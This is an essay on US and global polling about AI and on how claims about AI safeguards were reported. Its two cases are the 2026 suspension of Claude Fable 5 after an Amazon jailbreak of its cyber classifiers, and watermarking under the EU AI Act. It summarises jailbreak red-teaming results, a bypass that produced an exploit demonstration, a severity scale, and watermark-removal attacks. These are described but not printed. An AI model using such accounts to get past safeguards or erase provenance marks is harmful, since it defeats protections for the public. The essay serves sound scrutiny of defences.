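*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey of 2,140 US adults by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. Of those surveyed, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly and about a quarter at the right pace. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans.

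Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Some 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

The share of Americans who are worried about AI depends on the question. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), published by Our World in Data, compares five surveys with randomly recruited samples. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, but by very different margins. The Pew Research Center offered a middle option, which 37% chose, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or good in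 people's daily lives, and 55% chose harm and 34% good.

Roser writes that 73% of Americans "believe there is a risk" that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That goes a little beyond Quinnipiac's question, which asked about concern. Someone can be somewhat concerned about a danger without having decided that it is real. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which only 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely and 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

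Opinion outside the United States is more mixed. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reports that optimism outweighed concern across 37 countries surveyed by Gallup, although worry was high in Western ones. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, counts 34 countries where feelings were more positive than negative. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey in 32 countries, found almost equal levels of excitement and nervousness, often in the same people. Respondents in Asia and Latin America were more excited on average, and those in Europe and North America were more nervous.

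### Whether a worried public can be falsely reassured

In polls, three quarters of Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, and many want independent standards. This is good evidence that Americans are not generally complacent about AI. It is weaker evidence about the effect of news stories about AI defenses, because people might have been even more worried without them.

Changes in public concern over time don't show whether reports about defenses affect it either. In Pew's surveys, the ratio of concerned to excited Americans rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one in 2026, though Pew asked a slightly different question in the first survey. Many other things happened in those years, including the release of ChatGPT. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about that outcome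 rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed (45% and 44%). Reports about defenses are unlikely to explain a change in only one political group, unless the two groups read very different coverage.

A national poll could also miss a real effect because few people read about any one defense. Suppose 3% of adults see a story, and one in ten of them stops worrying about AI as a result. National concern would fall by 0.3 percentage points, about a tenth of AP-NORC's 2.9-point margin of error. The story could still mislead many of the people deciding whether to use the product.

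Answers about AI in general are a poor guide to beliefs about a specific protection. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 81% said they would want both a human and an AI to read their medical scans, even if the AI alone had proved more accurate than a human. This suggests that good test results don't necessarily make people willing to rely on a system alone. But the question was hypothetical, and people may be less careful with a tool they already find convenient.

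Someone who fears that AI will threaten humanity could still connect an agent to a work inbox after reading that the agent resists 99% of prompt injections. To find out whether this happens, pollsters would have to ask users of a particular product what they think it protects them from and how often they expect that protection to fail.

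## How governments have used claims about safeguards

Overstated claims about a safeguard could do more damage when officials act on them, because a government can take a product away from everyone or write an unreliable technique into law. In June 2026, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 after learning of a gap in its safeguards. In 2024, the European Union passed a law requiring companies to mark AI-generated content, and watermarking is the best-known technique for doing this. In both cases, claims changed as they passed between companies, officials and reporters. However, two prominent cases can't show how governments usually treat such claims.

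### What Anthropic claimed at launch

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and only selected partners could use it. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with classifiers that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

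Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes Fable 5 as a model "made safe for general use". It reports that an outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. It also warns that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that the UK AI Security Institute had "made progress towards one" in a short test.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the full test results, which are less reassuring. The 1,000 hours was a rough estimate based on about 100,000 attempts, and participants spent that time attacking Opus 4.8, with safeguards similar but not identical to Fable 5's. The private part of the bounty, which used Fable 5 itself, had received only 2,000 submissions, none successful. Participants also could not automate their attacks through Anthropic's programming interface or return to an earlier point in a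 conversation after a block. SecurityWeek repeated the 1,000-hour figure, and its readers had no reason to suspect that most of the attacks were on a different model.

The card also quotes the UK institute's interim findings. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack, but not to complete long tasks reliably. The institute warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

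The launch post also reports that Fable 5 complied with none of an unnamed partner's harmful single requests, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. This result and the institute's can both be true, despite seeming to conflict, because the partner's attacks were static and the institute's were adaptive.

There was also good evidence that the safeguards were an improvement. When an automated attacker could start again after being blocked, it completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and its usual safeguards. Anthropic wrote in the card that it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The claim is useful and unusually specific, but someone who read "safe for general use" would probably have expected the safeguards to hold for longer.

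Anthropic's launch post said that outside organizations had failed to find a universal jailbreak "on long-form agentic tasks so far" and mentioned the UK institute's progress in the same sentence. Three days after the launch, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) dropped both qualifications and said that no testers had yet found a universal jailbreak, although it predicted that somebody eventually would. Quartz (2026) repeated this broader claim, attributing it to Anthropic and naming the UK institute among the testers that had found none. The claim was still true, but a reader would not have guessed that the institute had found a narrower jailbreak within hours.

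### Amazon's report and the directive

Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells its models. On the evening of June 11, it called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of the next day differ. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and provided no details of the threat. Officials said they had spent hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the new model. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users'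 nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone.

The Center for AI Safety newsletter *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes the Fable restriction as the first time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model. The legal basis was export control, which governments use to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. The Commerce Department didn't publish the order. According to the security firm Bright Defense's *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls*, the department also didn't disclose how much evidence such an order requires or how a company can appeal.

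Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and several agencies joined the technical talks. On June 26 the government let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional classifier.

### How serious the jailbreak was

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's account in a post on X, reported by Tom's Hardware. He said that a partner both sides trusted had found a jailbreak of the barrier between the consumer model and the unrestricted one, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks also argued that a company that had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon could hardly call a way around its safeguards minor. A White House official told Politico, according to the privacy association IAPP, that export controls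 were "a last resort after begging them for hours".

Officials could reasonably have acted even on weak evidence. Anthropic had said that the model could cause serious damage without safeguards, and several companies were warning that the safeguards had a gap. A few weeks without a new product might seem minor compared with a wave of cyberattacks, but that depends on how likely the attacks were, and the government published no estimate. The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for acting. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a separate concern that an organization connected with China had gained access to Mythos, which stronger classifiers on Fable 5 would not have addressed.

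Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything. Its main argument, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), was that the jailbreak had revealed nothing dangerous. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that three less capable models, including one from a Chinese company, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could write the same demonstration, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic also argued that withdrawing a model over every narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry.

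Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and believed she was the only outside expert to have done so. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused one kind of request about this code but accepted another, which Moussouris considers the ordinary defensive work of repairing a program and testing the repair. Turning the answers into test scripts took several manual steps. She concluded that this was "not a guardrail bypass" and that any attempt to stop it would make the model worse at defense.

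Moussouris sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department and had spent years negotiating exemptions for defensive security work in an international export-control agreement. Other specialists joined her in an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, but by her account they hadn't read Amazon's report. Their signatures are evidence of how much defenders valued the model, but they don't independently confirm what the report contained.

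Her conclusion that there was no bypass goes slightly too far. Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that dangerous ones would be less likely to slip through. It calls this a safety margin, and it conceded that Amazon's technique had got into it. The researchers had therefore obtained something the safeguards were set to block, which makes the technique a jailbreak, although apparently a minor one.

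Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is strong evidence that Amazon's examples were harmless, since anyone could have got the same answers elsewhere. But the flaws in those examples were known or planted, and easy enough for weaker models to find, so the examples could not show whether the same technique would have worked on a flaw that only Fable 5 could find. That possibility mattered most to the government, and Anthropic's post reports no test of it.

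Some news coverage made the jailbreak sound much worse than the public evidence did. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* stated, without attribution, that the workaround "opened the full cyber abilities" of the stronger model. It later quoted Anthropic's statement that the technique had found only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, but did not point out the conflict. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, instead reported that several experts believed nobody had shown access to dangerous new abilities.

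Fortune (2026) changed Moussouris's position more subtly. According to a caption, she had found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. In her post, she denied that the jailbreak was a bypass at all. A reader of the caption would think that Moussouris and the government agreed about the danger and disagreed only about whether to accept it.

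### "In over 99% of cases"

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic wrote that its new classifier blocked the "specific technique described in the Amazon report" in "over 99% of cases". The figure covers one known technique, so it does not mean that the classifier stops 99% of jailbreaks, hacking requests or attackers.

Anthropic's post does not include the number of cases or how the company chose them. A tester would need about 300 independent attempts with no failures to be 95% confident that a classifier blocks more than 99% of attempts (0.99^300 is about 0.05), and more if some got through. Anthropic may well have run that many, but the figure would still come from a static test.

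According to the same post, when the technique does get through, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. If so, the remaining failures matter less than the percentage suggests. But the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and Anthropic did not publish how many more. Moussouris had predicted that the behavior could not "meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defense. She seems to have been right about the harm to defenders, although Anthropic did block the reported technique.

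Reporters and other writers changed the 99% claim in different ways. Tom's Hardware kept the phrase "that specific technique" and explained that the classifier targets the reported prompt, while the model itself can still identify the vulnerabilities. Bright Defense wrote of "tested cases", making explicit what Anthropic had left readers to infer.

*Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026), a page on the aggregator ThreatCluster, says the classifier blocks "over 99% of attempts to exploit this vulnerability". That sounds almost the same but could include attempts by people who adapt the technique.

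In CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, Johnson misquoted "over 99%" as "99.9%". This was probably a slip, but "over 99%" allows for almost 10 failures in 1,000 cases, while 99.9% means one. Johnson also wrote that Anthropic had yet to see a jailbreak that affected the model's restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, but the company had claimed only that nobody had found a *universal* jailbreak and that the reported ones were minor.

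Johnson's article misstates the number that other writers are most likely to copy, but it is otherwise careful and more useful than many shorter accounts. Johnson explains that weaker models could do what Amazon had reported, and warns that the new classifier would probably make Fable 5 harder to use for defense.

### "Extraordinarily strong"

Others repeated a second claim from Anthropic's post about the relaunch. Anthropic wrote that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing center for AI models, had tested both the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong".

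This is the company's description of a government judgment. The company doesn't say which attacks CAISI used, how long the tests took or what CAISI compared the safeguards with. The word "agree" suggests that CAISI accepted Anthropic's description, but the post doesn't quote anyone at the center. In a public statement quoted by Johnson, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said only that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", and approving a product's release is different from rating its safeguards.

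A US official gave a less flattering account in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), saying that CAISI and the National Security Agency had at first judged Anthropic's changes inadequate and that this had led to further fixes. The two accounts are compatible if CAISI thought the safeguards were strong overall but inadequate against the reported technique, or if it changed its mind after the fixes. But they give readers very different impressions, and both come from people with an interest in how the public sees the episode.

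Later versions of the claim differ in how clearly they name its source. Bright Defense kept the words "Anthropic said". Immersive Labs, a security training company, wrote in its blog post *Fable 5 is back* that CAISI had "conducted independent testing that rated the safeguards as strong". The post dropped "extraordinarily", which made the praise more modest, but it also dropped Anthropic as the source. This made the claim more authoritative, because a reader would think that the government had published a rating.

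CAISI could settle the matter by publishing its results. But according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, officials reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. If that policy continues, reporters will have to rely on company announcements and unnamed officials to learn what government testers found.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Part of the dispute arose because the company and the government had no common way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

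| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

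The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. The final level can be higher, for example if the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, but it cannot be lower. But if the score for capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is.

Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell shortly before its disclosure would have given attackers something new, so it would have scored high on capability gain. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

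The scale would not have settled the argument about Amazon's report, but it shows that the two sides disagreed about the first criterion, capability gain. On Anthropic's account, weaker models could do everything in the report, so the gain was zero and the jailbreak was CJS-0. On the government's account, the technique opened a way to a dangerous model's full abilities, which could put it near the top of the scale. Anthropic scored the output that had already been demonstrated, while officials worried about what the technique might produce next.

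The July document also explains which uses of Fable 5 the classifiers are supposed to block, and it makes the case look less clear-cut than either side had suggested. It classes repairing simple or already identified vulnerabilities as benign, and finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find as "low-risk dual use", which Anthropic often allows. But it classes developing exploits as high-risk, and Amazon's researchers had obtained one demonstration of an exploit. That supports the government's view that the safeguards had let through something they should have stopped, even if a much weaker model could have written the same code.

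Measuring capability gain against other available tools is sensible for a single jailbreak, but it can understate the combined risk of jailbreaks across the industry. Suppose five companies release models that can all write the same dangerous program, and someone finds a jailbreak for each. An attacker who loses access to one model can use another, so each jailbreak adds little and gets a low score. Together, the jailbreaks would give attackers an ability that none of the companies meant to provide. The assessor can raise the level at discretion, but the draft doesn't list this situation among its examples of when to do so.

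News coverage can also raise a jailbreak's severity score. A technique receives the maximum score for discoverability once it is public, and Fortune's article on Amazon's report printed the wording of the request in its opening sentence. If the request was as harmless as Moussouris believes, publishing it did no damage. But a reporter who printed the method for a more serious jailbreak would make that jailbreak more severe by the scale's definition.

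The four criteria would be more useful to reporters than the final number. Readers can't tell from "Researchers jailbreak Fable 5" whether the gap is trivial or dangerous. Reporters could make that clear by adding a few words about what the attacker gained, whether the method worked on other tasks and how much skill it took. However, the scale rates only jailbreaks that somebody has found, so a score doesn't show how many remain undiscovered.

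### Watermarks and the duty to mark AI content

A watermark is a hidden signal that an AI generator adds to a picture, recording or text so that a detector can recognize it later. Unlike the defenses discussed so far, it isn't designed to stop people from misusing the generator. But governments have relied on claims about it in much the same way, and anyone who wants to pass off a fake as real has a reason to attack it.

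In July 2023, seven leading AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. In its summary, the White House said the companies would develop "robust technical mechanisms", such as watermarking, so that users know when content is AI-generated. The commitments themselves were narrower than this summary. They covered only sound and images, not text, and only systems that a company introduced after developing its watermark. In his executive order on AI that October, President Biden told the Commerce Department to prepare guidance on watermarking, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

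The month after the commitments, Google DeepMind introduced SynthID, a watermark for AI-generated images. The company acknowledged in its announcement that SynthID was not foolproof against extreme changes to an image. Pushmeet Kohli, a DeepMind researcher, told the BBC that the company would still recognize an image after people changed its color, contrast or size, but he described the release as experimental. People make these edits routinely, without trying to remove a watermark. Surviving them is like passing a static test, and the watermark may still fail against someone who tries to erase it.

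Researchers soon gave reasons to expect such failures. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, no watermark can stop every attacker with realistic computing power from removing it while preserving the content's quality. Later tests supported this for images. In a removal contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference, the winning team erased 95.7% of the watermarks with little loss of quality. In *UnMarker* (2025), Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo attacked several other watermarks, and even the best detector then recognized only 43% of the images.

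Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of systems that generate sound, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", and providers must take into account the limits of each type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The law doesn't require watermarks, so providers can use other methods, such as information attached to the file.

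These qualifying words fit the evidence well. A provider can comply with a mark that a skilled person could remove, as long as nobody knows how to make a much better one at a reasonable cost. Someone who hears only that "the EU requires AI content to be watermarked" might wrongly conclude that an unmarked picture is real. Even if every company obeyed the law, people could still remove marks or generate pictures with free software that never added one.

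The duty has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving providers of systems already on the market until February 2027 to comply.

### Whether news coverage influenced officials

Neither case shows that news coverage changed a government's decision. In the Fable 5 episode, Amazon told officials about the jailbreak by telephone before reporters knew about it. The officials then spoke to Anthropic and, according to Axios, ran their own tests. The government had already decided to lift the controls, so an inaccurate article about the 99% figure could not have influenced that decision.

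Government testers had attacked Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers themselves, so they had little need to learn about the company's safeguards from the news. But cabinet members and White House staff ordered the restrictions, and there is no public evidence of what they had read about Fable 5 in the three days after its launch.

The company's own claims may have mattered more than any news report. Officials told Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken their concerns seriously enough, given the expectations set before the release. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been "overly confident". If officials took "safe for general use" to mean the safeguards would hold, even a minor jailbreak could have looked like a broken promise. An announcement that stressed the UK institute's early success might have led them to expect some jailbreaks and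 to ask how serious this one was. This is only a guess, because the same officials also complained about the company's manner during the calls and might have reacted the same way to a more modest announcement.

News coverage could also have affected the three weeks of negotiation. The open letter and Moussouris's criticism were widely reported and gave the administration a political reason to settle quickly. But Anthropic was changing its safeguards during the same weeks, and the official quoted by Axios attributed the release to those changes. A single episode isn't enough to separate the effects of several possible causes.

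Companies made their watermarking promises to the White House in person, and European legislators spent months negotiating with governments and industry. The phrase "as far as this is technically feasible" in the European law suggests that its drafters knew about the technique's limits. Enthusiastic coverage of SynthID and similar tools may have increased support for requiring AI-generated content to be marked, but so did public alarm about deepfakes, which did not depend on claims about a defense.

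No published study appears to have traced a news story about an AI defense into a bill, a hearing or an official decision. Researchers could start with transcripts of legislative hearings, which are public and easy to search. For each mention of a named defense or success rate, they could record whether the speaker cited a paper, a company or a news report, and compare the claim with the original test. This would show how often overstated claims reach lawmakers, and by what route. Finding out whether the claims changed any votes would also require interviews with lawmakers' staff, who may not remember where they first read a number.

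Officials who are briefed directly can also be given overstated claims. A company has the same reasons to present its tests favorably to a minister as to a reporter, and a rival or business partner may have reasons to present a failure as serious. Reporters publish what they are told, so other people can check it. In the Fable 5 case, Amazon's report, the directive and CAISI's results all remained private, so the public had to judge the government's decision from what each side chose to say about them.
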